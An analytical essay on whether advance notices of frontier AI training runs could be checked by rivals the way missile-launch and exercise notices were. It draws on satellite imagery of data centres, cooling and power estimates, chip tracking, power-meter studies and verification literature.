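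According to Maitre and Meyzonnade's *The HCoC at Twenty* (2022), only about a third of subscribers filed annual declarations in 2005, but more than two-thirds did so a few years later. They credit easier paperwork, including a short form, for the increase, which came mostly from countries without missiles. They call the record of countries with missiles or space rockets "perfectly satisfactory". Outsiders cannot check these claims because the rate of submission is not public, and the paper comes from a project that the European Union funds to support the Code.

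The best-documented gap had little to do with secrecy. Arms Control Today (2008) reported that Russia suspended its launch notices under the Code in early 2008. According to Arab News, Russia complained that the United States sent no notices of its missile tests and that about half the members failed to file annual declarations. The United States had planned to base its notices on a joint system it was negotiating with Russia, but that system never came into operation. In May 2010 the United States promised to announce its commercial and NASA space launches and "the majority" of its ICBM and SLBM launches. The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches* pointed out that the American note did not identify the exceptions.

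Moscow could tell without a satellite that the United States was not sending notices under the Code. The United States was not hiding its ICBM and SLBM tests, since it still notified Moscow of those launches under the 1988 agreement. Reciprocity explains this episode better than detection does. But Russia had suspended its part in a treaty on conventional forces in Europe the month before, so the episode may simply have been part of a wider quarrel with the West.

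The notices have since continued through a worse dispute. In May 2022, the Code's annual meeting ended early because members could not agree on whether their public statement should mention the invasion of Ukraine. Brockmann and Héau report that members kept exchanging information, including about missile tests.

The Code has no verification system, but its subscribers' launches can still be observed. The HCoC Project (2023) points out that American satellites and radars can detect missiles and rockets as they ignite. A launching state also has to warn ships and aircraft, regardless of the Code. A subscriber that hid a long-range test from the others probably could not hide it from the United States. Membership is also voluntary, so the good record comes from states that chose to be open. Some governments that might find notices inconvenient, including China, Pakistan and Iran, have not joined.

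### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are closer to the Cold War case because they are nuclear-armed rivals that have fought several wars. In the winter of 1986–87, India held a very large exercise, Brasstacks, near the Pakistani border. Pakistan feared an invasion and moved its own forces forward, and the two governments had to negotiate a withdrawal. In April 1991, they agreed to notify each other in advance of major exercises and to avoid holding them close to the border. The agreement does not provide for observers or inspections.

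India and Pakistan extended their notifications to missile tests on 3 October 2005. The *Agreement between India and Pakistan On Pre-Notification of Flight Testing*, in the Peace Agreements Database, requires each side to announce any test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile, from land or sea, at least three days before a five-day launch window opens. The database lists no enforcement mechanism in the text. Arms Control Today reports that both sides also agreed to keep flight paths and landing points away from the border and the Line of Control in Kashmir. The agreement runs for five-year terms, and either side can leave on six months' notice, according to the copy from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2005). Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005) reported that in the same talks the two governments decided to upgrade the hotline between their directors of military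 operations and open another between their foreign secretaries.

There is no well-documented case of a false notice under either accord. This is weak evidence, because neither government appears to publish a list of its notices, so outsiders can't count missing ones. A missile that flew from India into Pakistan in March 2022 wasn't a clear breach. India said it had fired the missile by accident, and if so, it couldn't have given three days' notice. A Pakistani official thought it was a BrahMos, a cruise missile, and the 2005 agreement covers only ballistic missiles, as Deccan Herald's *Missile misfire* explains.

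Pakistan has no early-warning satellites, and India fires many of its test missiles from its east coast, more than 1,000 kilometres away, so Pakistan's own sensors can hardly be what keeps India honest. But both governments usually publicise their successful tests, often with film, because they want the other to know that the missiles work. They also issue public warnings when they close sea and air space, and anyone can compare these warnings with a notice. Exercises near the border are easier to observe because each army has radios and agents close by. The two accords suggest that rivals with modest instruments can keep exchanging notices, at least about things that neither particularly wants to hide.

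### How much does checking explain?

For missile launches, checking was probably only a small part of why the notices were honest. Notices took little effort to send, failing to send one endangered the sender, and the exchange continued through the gap in Russia's satellite coverage in 2014 and 2015. Russian radars could still detect an incoming attack during the gap. Sensors may matter more for detecting attacks than for checking notices, because a country can accept a launch notice more calmly if it would soon find out that the missile was heading towards it.

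At sea, witnesses on both ships helped settle complaints, but the two navies probably followed the rules mainly because both wanted to sail freely and could complain in private.

Checking mattered more for military exercises, because a government planning an invasion has much more reason to mislead than one testing a permitted missile. Compliance improved after 1986, when inspections became compulsory, but Gorbachev was also improving relations with the West in those years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. In early 2022, Russia was still dishonest about its plans despite the satellite pictures.

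Weak checking explains much of why the declarations on biological research failed to reassure anyone, and probably part of why the Soviet Union lied in them. A rival could not tell a complete list from an incomplete one. The claim that notices were credible mainly because rivals could check them fits this kind of declaration best, since the sender has a strong reason to hide something that the receiver would otherwise miss. It fits launch notices worst, although they are the usual example.

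## What can a rival see of frontier AI development from outside?

Frontier AI needs enormous buildings, unlike secret work on germs. Companies train and run their most capable models in data centres full of specialised chips, and the largest use about as much electricity as San Diego. Epoch AI, a research group that studies these sites through satellite images, permits and company statements, covered 96 of them in late November 2026. The computing equipment at those 96 sites could draw 15.1 gigawatts in total, more than New York City's peak demand.

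The record for power capacity at a single AI data center site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. No major power could overlook sites this large. But the chips are indoors and a finished model is a computer file, so a rival who finds a site still has to infer most of what matters about it.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit based on the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the number of 8-bit arithmetic operations a site could perform each second at full speed and divides it by the H100's figure, about 2 × 10¹⁵. A site capable of 10²⁰ operations a second therefore counts as about 50,000 H100-equivalents.

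### Construction

An analyst can follow construction by comparing satellite images taken weeks or months apart. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres across, which is enough to show when land was cleared or a large roof was completed. In commercial images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less, the analyst can also see cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. These features help distinguish a data centre from a warehouse of the same size, which has loading bays and lorries instead.

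Satellite imagery is good enough to catch a false announcement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100-megawatt site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows a marked perimeter and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the foundations were still unfinished, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but anyone who relied on the announcement would have misjudged the site's progress by months.

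Finding a site that nobody has announced is much harder. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media posts or existing databases, and only then looks for it in overhead images. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched one county for freshly cleared land and compared the new buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They would have had far fewer leads in a country with a controlled press and few company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that an analyst could reliably find even very large sites from images alone.

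A government has better satellites and more analysts than a research group, but it would still have to deal with false leads. If a program scanned images of a million large buildings and wrongly flagged only one ordinary building in every thousand, it would produce about 1,000 false leads, probably more than the number of real AI sites in any one country. Someone would then have to check each lead by other means.

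Construction images also become less useful once the building is finished. Before the roof goes on, an analyst can sometimes see how the floor is laid out for server racks. Afterwards, the outside changes little.

### Heat and cooling

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. At most large sites the equipment for this stands around the building or on its roof, where an analyst can count it. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's type, its size and its fans are a good guide to how much heat it can remove. It uses this to estimate the power available for computing:

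power for computing = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. A second calculation turns the power into a number of chips:

number of chips = power for computing ÷ (power per chip × allowance for the rest of the equipment)

If each chip draws 1,000 watts and the servers and network add another 74 per cent, a site with 100 megawatts for computing holds about 57,000 chips.

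Estimates of cooling capacity have been fairly accurate in the few cases where analysts could check them. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated the capacity of seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. Where Epoch AI had only less direct reference figures, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of those figures. The model is probably less accurate than that range suggests, because the analysts had tuned it partly on the same references. They expect four in five of their estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, though the specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two.

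Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also excludes some designs whose cooling is hard to analyse from above, including Amazon's standard design.

The step from power to chips is less certain, since nobody outside can see the chips. Analysts usually infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, and a wrong inference can greatly distort their estimate of a site's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more power for computing than Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, but less computing capacity, at about 820,000 H100-equivalents compared with about 1.1 million. Huawei's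 site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gets less than half as much computing from each megawatt as Colossus 2 does. An analyst who knew a site's power exactly, but not its chips, could misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of more than two.

Cooling equipment also gives some evidence of whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows that site building by building. In March 2026 one building had new cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no water vapour rose from the towers, so the analysts did not count it as fully working. They counted it in May, because cars were parked in front and some of the fans appeared as coloured smears in the image. A satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments, which makes a turning fan look smeared.

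By August three buildings appeared to be running, with 170 megawatts for computing and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 7 per cent of the figure for Colossus 2. The analysts supplemented satellite images by inferring the chip models partly from which chips were available and adjusting for a reported 76 per cent occupancy of server racks in the area. They also can't tell from turning fans how hard the chips are working.

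Thermal satellites might help with that. The Federation of American Scientists recommends research on them and cites HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can measure heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. At that resolution, an analyst might compare the warmth of individual roofs and cooling units.

### Electricity

Outsiders can separately estimate a site's size from its electricity supply. At Musk's older Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility published a map that listed one substation at 8 megawatts and another at 150. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst saw a third about as big as the second and inferred another 150 megawatts, which matched the additional supply the company had requested. This worked because the utility had published the capacity of a similar substation. Estimates from the site's cooling equipment ranged more widely, from about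 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published capacity of 300.

Some sites also generate their own electricity with gas turbines, which are large enough to count from above. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the older Colossus site, where the company had permission for only 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extras, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

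Exhaust gases can show whether turbines are running. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution across the mainland United States every hour, to examine Colossus 2. The researchers saw nitrogen oxide emissions rise as the site's power plant came into use, reaching levels far above what the permit implied. TEMPO's pixels measure 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so the method needs a strong source. It would help little with a data centre that takes its electricity from the grid.

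A utility's records would be more revealing. Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, while a data centre draws a large and nearly constant load. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) warns that many other customers also draw such a load, including smelters, paper mills and chip factories. It cites 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. An analyst with only the electricity bill could not tell such a mine from an AI site. A rival government would not normally have even the bill, because the other country's utilities would have to cooperate.

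### Chip purchases and shipments

Satellites can't track chips, but the companies that make and sell them leave records. These records are useful because the industry is so concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory those processors need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips.

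Analysts can estimate the world's total stock of AI chips fairly well. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a January 2026 total based on company accounts and analysts' estimates. It is harder to identify who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a later count of 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to their owners. Another 1.1 million were in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

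They think investigators could probably trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would limit the size of any hidden cluster, but only very loosely, since the largest site anyone has found has about a million chips.

A rival that knows who bought a chip may also still not know where it is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites that Epoch AI had identified held only 15 per cent of the world's chips. Coverage has since improved, and on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The first figure counts chips and the second measures capacity, but even by the higher figure, the location of about half the total is unknown.

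Customs records can help a rival track AI hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposed using them to follow the main components of large AI sites, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate where chips are. However, foreign customs records don't cover chips that China both makes and installs at home. For example, TechNode (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia.

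Even a perfect record of chip shipments wouldn't show who rents the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that a developer can rent capacity in another country, so the location of the hardware is a poor guide to who is using it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses computing power without something like a customer-identification scheme.

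### How small a site can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten tried to find the site size at which each detection method stops working. They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements on AI and separated finding hidden chips from tracking new chips and supervising known ones. They then considered sites with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100s, using equipment catalogues, surveys of American buildings and earlier research. They did no detection experiments of their own.

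| H100s | Power and heat | Satellite images | Electricity records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for the size of the building | Clear to the utility, but similar to a crypto mine or factory |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Similar to many mid-size customers |
| 100 | About 100 kW | No distinctive equipment | One of millions of similar customers |

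The largest of these sites, with 10,000 chips, stands out because it has cooling towers on a fairly small building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips does not need cooling towers, and its building looks like many others.

Other methods also work less well on smaller sites. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they photograph the same outside walls and need access to the other country's airspace. Small sites also yield fewer informants and public documents, because they employ fewer people and attract less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten give no limits for intercepted communications or ground sensors that pick up vibration and noise. They regard ground sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, since somebody has to place them near the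 site.

The limit of 10,000 chips is uncertain because it comes from one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this does not establish the smallest site anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The test also involved sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

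A site near this limit, with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed, would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a fixed number of operations, from 10²⁴ in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the most lenient. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed the strictest threshold in about two weeks, but a site with 10,000 would need about four years to reach the most lenient one.

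Two earlier reports were also cautious about satellites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated visual and infrared satellites as highly feasible and ready within a year, assuming strong political support. But they thought satellite information was unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and that analysts might struggle even to tell a data centre from other industrial buildings. They recommended tracking chips from the factory instead. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list satellite images among 15 supplementary methods, mainly for deciding which sites to inspect, rather than among their six main ways to verify an agreement.

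The later work on real sites partly resolves the first doubt. New AI chips produce so much heat in so little space that a large modern AI site needs much more cooling than an ordinary data centre. At Horinger, the analysts saw cooling on that scale in two of the three zones and concluded that the third was not for AI. Judging sites by their cooling works less well for older or smaller ones, and Scher and Thiergart's main worry remains. Developers are getting better at training one model across several distant sites, so an important training run may not need a large site.

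Detection is probably getting easier for a rival that wants to follow the most powerful models, because their developers keep building larger sites. But it gets harder each year for a rival that fears a particular dangerous ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times more efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Going by the sizes in the table, its training site would no longer have stood out.

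### From the building to the model

A rival's knowledge of a site can be arranged as a ladder. Each step is harder to reach from outside than the one before.

| What the rival wants to know | Best outside evidence | How far it goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the site exist? | Construction, cooling and power equipment | Good for large sites, poor below about 10 MW |
| How big is it? | Cooling units, substations, chip purchases | Power often within a factor of 1.4, computing less certain |
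| Is it running? | Moving fans, water vapour, exhaust gases | Often possible building by building |
| What is it running? | Leaks, news reports, spies | Satellite images give almost no help |
| What can the resulting model do? | Tests of a released model | Little before release, except from insiders |

Unaided observation works only through the third step. The same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions with an existing one (inference), and the fans run in both cases. TechNode's sources said DeepSeek planned to use its new site for inference and had no current plans to train models there. If DeepSeek changed its mind, the building might look the same. Outsiders often don't know which developer is using a site, either. Epoch AI notes that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from larger companies under arrangements that are often secret.

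A rival probably couldn't establish what a site's chips are doing from intercepted internet traffic, because during training the chips exchange most of their data over the site's internal network, where an outsider can't pick it up. Baker and colleagues think that measurements of power use might help distinguish training from inference but are too coarse to check compliance with most specific rules. Security features in the chips, or devices attached to them, would provide better evidence, but both need the owner's cooperation and could put trade secrets at risk.

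Spies can gather information without the rival's permission. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence work among their six main methods, though they call its effectiveness unclear. Large projects give spies many people to approach. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, and these counts exclude most of the staff who built and maintained the data centres. The number of people involved may fall as AI takes over more of the research.

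Even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The size of a training site is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because two companies with identical chips can get very different results depending on their data and methods. Before a company releases a model, a rival may know how many megawatts its training used but very little about its capabilities. After release, the rival can test it like any other customer.

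## Would a notice of a training run match anything a rival can observe?

A missile launch notice gives a date, a launch area and an impact area, and a rival with satellites and radars can check all three. A government that announced a training run in the same way would give a start date, a site and an amount of computation. From outside, a rival could confirm that the site exists and is large enough for the run, but not that the run took place.

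### A notice for 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a government announces that a company will start training a model at a named site on 1 March, using 10²⁶ operations. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than that, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026).

Suppose also that the site has 100,000 H100 chips. In 16-bit arithmetic, which developers commonly use for training, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, however. Meta reported in 2024 that it got 38 to 43 per cent of full speed when training its largest Llama 3 model. At 40 per cent, the run would take

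10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 of these chips draw about 10 megawatts, so this site would draw about 100 megawatts, making it easily large enough for satellites to find.

Even the number of operations is ambiguous. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a run in 8-bit arithmetic could reach 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. The sender would have to specify the number format, and the rival would have to trust that the stated format was true.

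In March, the rival's satellites photograph the site. Analysts count enough cooling units for roughly 100 megawatts and see that the fans are turning, which fits the notice. But the photographs would look the same if the company had spent all month answering users' questions with an existing model.

The rival can at least detect a notice that describes an impossible run. If the fans stood still for most of March, the company couldn't have finished on time. If the site had cooling for only 10 megawatts, the run would have taken more than nine months. But a notice that passes these checks shows only that the company could have done the run.

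A rival would learn even less from observing the largest sites. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, could finish the same run in under three days. It could also use a tenth of its chips for a month while the rest served users. Analysts comparing images taken weeks apart would have little chance of noticing either.

A missing notice would be harder still to detect. An unannounced missile launch is alarming, but a rival could infer nothing from a busy data centre without a notice, because large sites run day and night on work that nobody has to announce.

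### What a power meter would add

A rival that could put a meter on the site's power supply would do much better. About once a second during training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, and the site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this pattern and wrote a program that tracks the rhythm as its speed changes. With at least two readings a second, the program recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data and gave a false alarm in 1 per cent of recordings without a main training run.

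A false-alarm rate of one per cent per five-minute recording would still mean almost three false alarms a day. Combining the recordings over 24 hours produced an alarm on only three of 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. Recordings from the power cable may therefore distinguish training from serving users, which look alike from a satellite.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on the power supply of a single H200, a later Nvidia chip, and ran 17 language models and 25 other programs on it. Their method separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy.

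Both methods need an instrument at the site, so the rival would need the owner's permission. The meter hasn't been tried on a real data centre, and the researchers had to devise their own model of how power use varies when a site serves users. Some other work, including inference in large batches, has a pattern of power use similar to that of training. The meter also cannot show which run is under way or how large it is, so if the company is allowed to do smaller training runs without notice, one of those might set off an alarm.

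A rival can't work out the size of a training run from its electricity use alone. The energy that an operation needs depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same power reading can fit different amounts of computation. Using measurements from A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared work a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, the amount was 116 per cent of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100 because the undeclared work may use a faster format. With much more cooperation, including the right to rerun the declared work, the figure fell to about 6 per cent.

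### A launch, an exercise and a training run

| | Missile launch | Military exercise | Training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear start and end | Yes, from ignition to impact | Partly; there are agreed dates, but troops can arrive early or stay on | No; developers pause runs, restart them and train old models further |
| Fixed place | A launch area and an impact area | A named area, sometimes with several ranges | One site or several, often rented |
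| Countable unit | One missile | Troops and tanks | Operations, which nobody can count from outside |
| Distinctive signature | Hot exhaust, then a predictable path | Tanks and camps, but not who commands them | None from outside; a rhythm at a power meter on the site |
| Time between detection and consequence | Minutes | Days or weeks | Weeks if the rival recognises the run early, none if it learns of it afterwards |
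| Link between the thing counted and the danger | Close; a similar missile could carry a warhead | Fairly close; the same troops could invade | Loose; equal computation can produce very different models |

A training run has more in common with a military exercise than with a missile launch. European governments argued over whether several exercises were really one, and in 2022 Russian troops stayed in Belarus after their exercise was due to end. Governments would probably have similar arguments over whether several training runs were really one, and over whether a run had ended. They would also have less to observe, because a training run has nothing as visible as the tanks in an exercise.

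The one clear advantage of a training run over a missile launch is that it gives a rival more time to respond. An ICBM reaches its target in about half an hour, whereas a rival that recognised a 29-day run in its first week would have three weeks to ask questions. This helps only if the rival recognises the run in time. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a government that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model learns of the run but gets no warning.

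False alarms would also last longer. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticises a proposal for the United States and China to deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. In one example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. Radar operators who mistake a missile test for an attack can correct themselves within minutes by calculating where the missile is heading, but analysts watching a data centre may have no similarly quick way to discover their mistake.

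### When does a run begin and end?

Large training runs are often interrupted. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, most of them unplanned. Each time, engineers resumed from a recently saved copy. Nobody would want a notice for each interruption, so an agreement would have to treat an interrupted run as a single run.

The right rule for longer gaps is less obvious. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations in March, sells access to it over the summer, and trains it further with another 6 × 10²⁵ in September. If these are two runs, both fall below 10²⁶ and neither needs a notice. If they are one, the company crossed the threshold in September and should have warned its rivals beforehand. The governments could agree to count all the computation that has ever gone into a model, but only the developer's records would show whether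 the September run had started from the March model or from scratch.

The end of a run is also hard to see. Engineers can test and use saved copies of the model before the run is over, and a company can keep the finished model to itself for months. Radar operators know that a missile test is over when the missile lands, but a rival may not know that a training run is over until the company releases the model.

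Location is also a problem, because developers no longer have to train a model in one building. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it was linking data centres in Georgia and Wisconsin so they could train models together. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers might combine even sites with about 5,000 chips for a large run. Twenty of these would match the site in the example, and each would draw only about 5 megawatts, which is too little for satellites to find the site reliably.

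An honest government could list all the sites in its notice, much as a notice of a military exercise gives the areas for each phase. The rival could check the capacity of each site, but it could not tell from outside whether the sites were working on the same model. Daley calls this an accounting problem rather than a detection problem, because the rival may know every site and still not know which sites' capacity to add together.

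Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to stay in a few big data centres unless governments restrict training. If governments did, cheats would probably spread their work out. A rule that only requires notice doesn't forbid any runs, so developers would have less reason to do this. If someone did, informants might be more useful than satellites. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and could check a wide range of claims.

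### New abilities without a large run

A rival might watch every run above 10²⁶ operations and still miss an important advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. According to AI Frontiers, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

A notice rule set at 10²⁶ operations would not have warned rivals about DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3. Judging by V3's size and the amount of text it was trained on, training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. R1's skill at reasoning came mainly from further training, in which the model practised on problems and software rewarded correct answers. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this stage used 512 chips and took less than two weeks. A site with 512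 chips looks like an ordinary commercial building.

However, R1 was catching up with a model that OpenAI had already released. If reaching a new level first takes much more computation than catching up, a rule meant only to warn of the first system to reach that level might still work.

Models can also do more when they use more computation to answer each question, and Daley observes that this can add new abilities without a new training run. In the worked example, serving users was the innocent explanation for a busy month. But if running a model for longer on each question can make it more capable, a month of ordinary use may also matter to a rival.

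Scher and Thiergart accept that international rules may eventually have to cover later training and use. Some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare already try to cover later training. One bans training an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations, a threshold the example site would reach in about 42 minutes. Another requires a licence for changes that make a model more capable, however little computation they take. The licence requirement comes closer to the real concern, but a satellite can't help enforce it.

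The amount of computation in a training run is only a rough measure of how dangerous the model will be. Even a rival that knew what the model could do would not know what its owner intended. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) argues that possession of a general-purpose model doesn't reveal how a government plans to use it. A rival can't be sure of the intentions behind a troop exercise either, but it can at least estimate what 100,000 troops could do.

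### Thresholds that go out of date

A fixed threshold covers less each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods get three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, so governments would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep covering models of the same ability. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better chips fit the same computation into smaller buildings, and that new training methods that need less communication between chips let developers use scattered or ordinary consumer hardware.

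Lowering the threshold would also mean that many more runs need a notice. Three of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require monitoring or a licence well below the level at which they ban training. Two start at 10²⁵ operations, which the site in the example would reach in under three days, and the strictest starts at 10²², which it would reach in about four minutes. A rival would receive too many notices to examine most of them, and many would come from sites too small for it to find.

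If governments left the threshold alone, notices would also become less informative, because developers keep building larger sites and runs of 10²⁶ operations would become routine. The European thresholds for military exercises also became less useful as armies shrank, but that took decades.

### Between missile silos and biotechnology

How hard it is for a rival to monitor AI depends partly on the technology itself. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 technologies, all of which states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, on two variables. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. When it is low, a rival needs inspectors to find out what is going on. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, letting inspectors in is risky because they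 may learn about many things that the agreement doesn't cover.

Missile silos do well on both counts, though long-range rockets did not at first. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for space flights. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both kinds of site, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, ICBMs stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute mainly to the change in the rockets rather than to better satellites. Long-range rockets also had few uses, so monitoring them revealed little about anything else.

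Biotechnology does badly on both. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and Daley notes that the building around it may hold valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology since 1953 in what they call the "dead zone", along with cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and space technology since 1970. States have reached almost no arms control agreements on these technologies. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, whose lack of verification Vaynman and Volpe count as support for their theory.

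They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because any sign that an AI system has a military purpose would probably lie deep in its software, and because both armies and civilian industries are adopting AI for many tasks. But AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied, so this is a forecast from their theory. The forecast also concerns limits on military AI systems, whereas a notice of a training run doesn't impose any limits.

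Daley places the computing sites used for frontier AI between silos and biotechnology, which seems more accurate for this purpose. A large training site is fixed in place, needs a lot of power and depends on a few chip suppliers, so a rival can find it in much the same way as a silo. The activity inside is more like biotechnology, because the same chips can do work that needs a notice and work that doesn't, and one site may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

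Nuclear power may be a closer match than either. In 1967 an American official argued that outsiders could often locate nuclear facilities on their own but rarely tell what went on inside without an inspection. The same is true of data centres today. According to Vaynman and Volpe, governments accepted nuclear inspections because the technology had few uses, so inspectors learned little about the rest of the economy or the armed forces. An inspector in a data centre could learn far more about both.

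Similar activities can also become easier to tell apart, as the history of rockets shows. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but its outside connections would be too slow for it to take part efficiently in a large training run. They think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment. An inspector would still have to check the connections, but would not need to read the developer's code.

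Vaynman and Volpe suggest another option, making rules about behaviour instead of capabilities, because a rival can more easily see what a government does with a technology than what it is developing. The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that others can respond only after the damage is done, whereas a notice is meant to prevent a surprise.

### The case for optimism

There is still a good case that governments could make notices of large runs work. Daley calls such a run a fairly visible industrial event, because it needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before anyone uses the model. He considers training compute a defensible thing to monitor for now, as a sign of possible danger rather than a measure of it. Under a hypothetical agreement he examines, the United States and China would declare every run above a threshold in advance. AI companies and data centres would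 have to keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare them with lists of chips. He doesn't expect satellites to do this checking.

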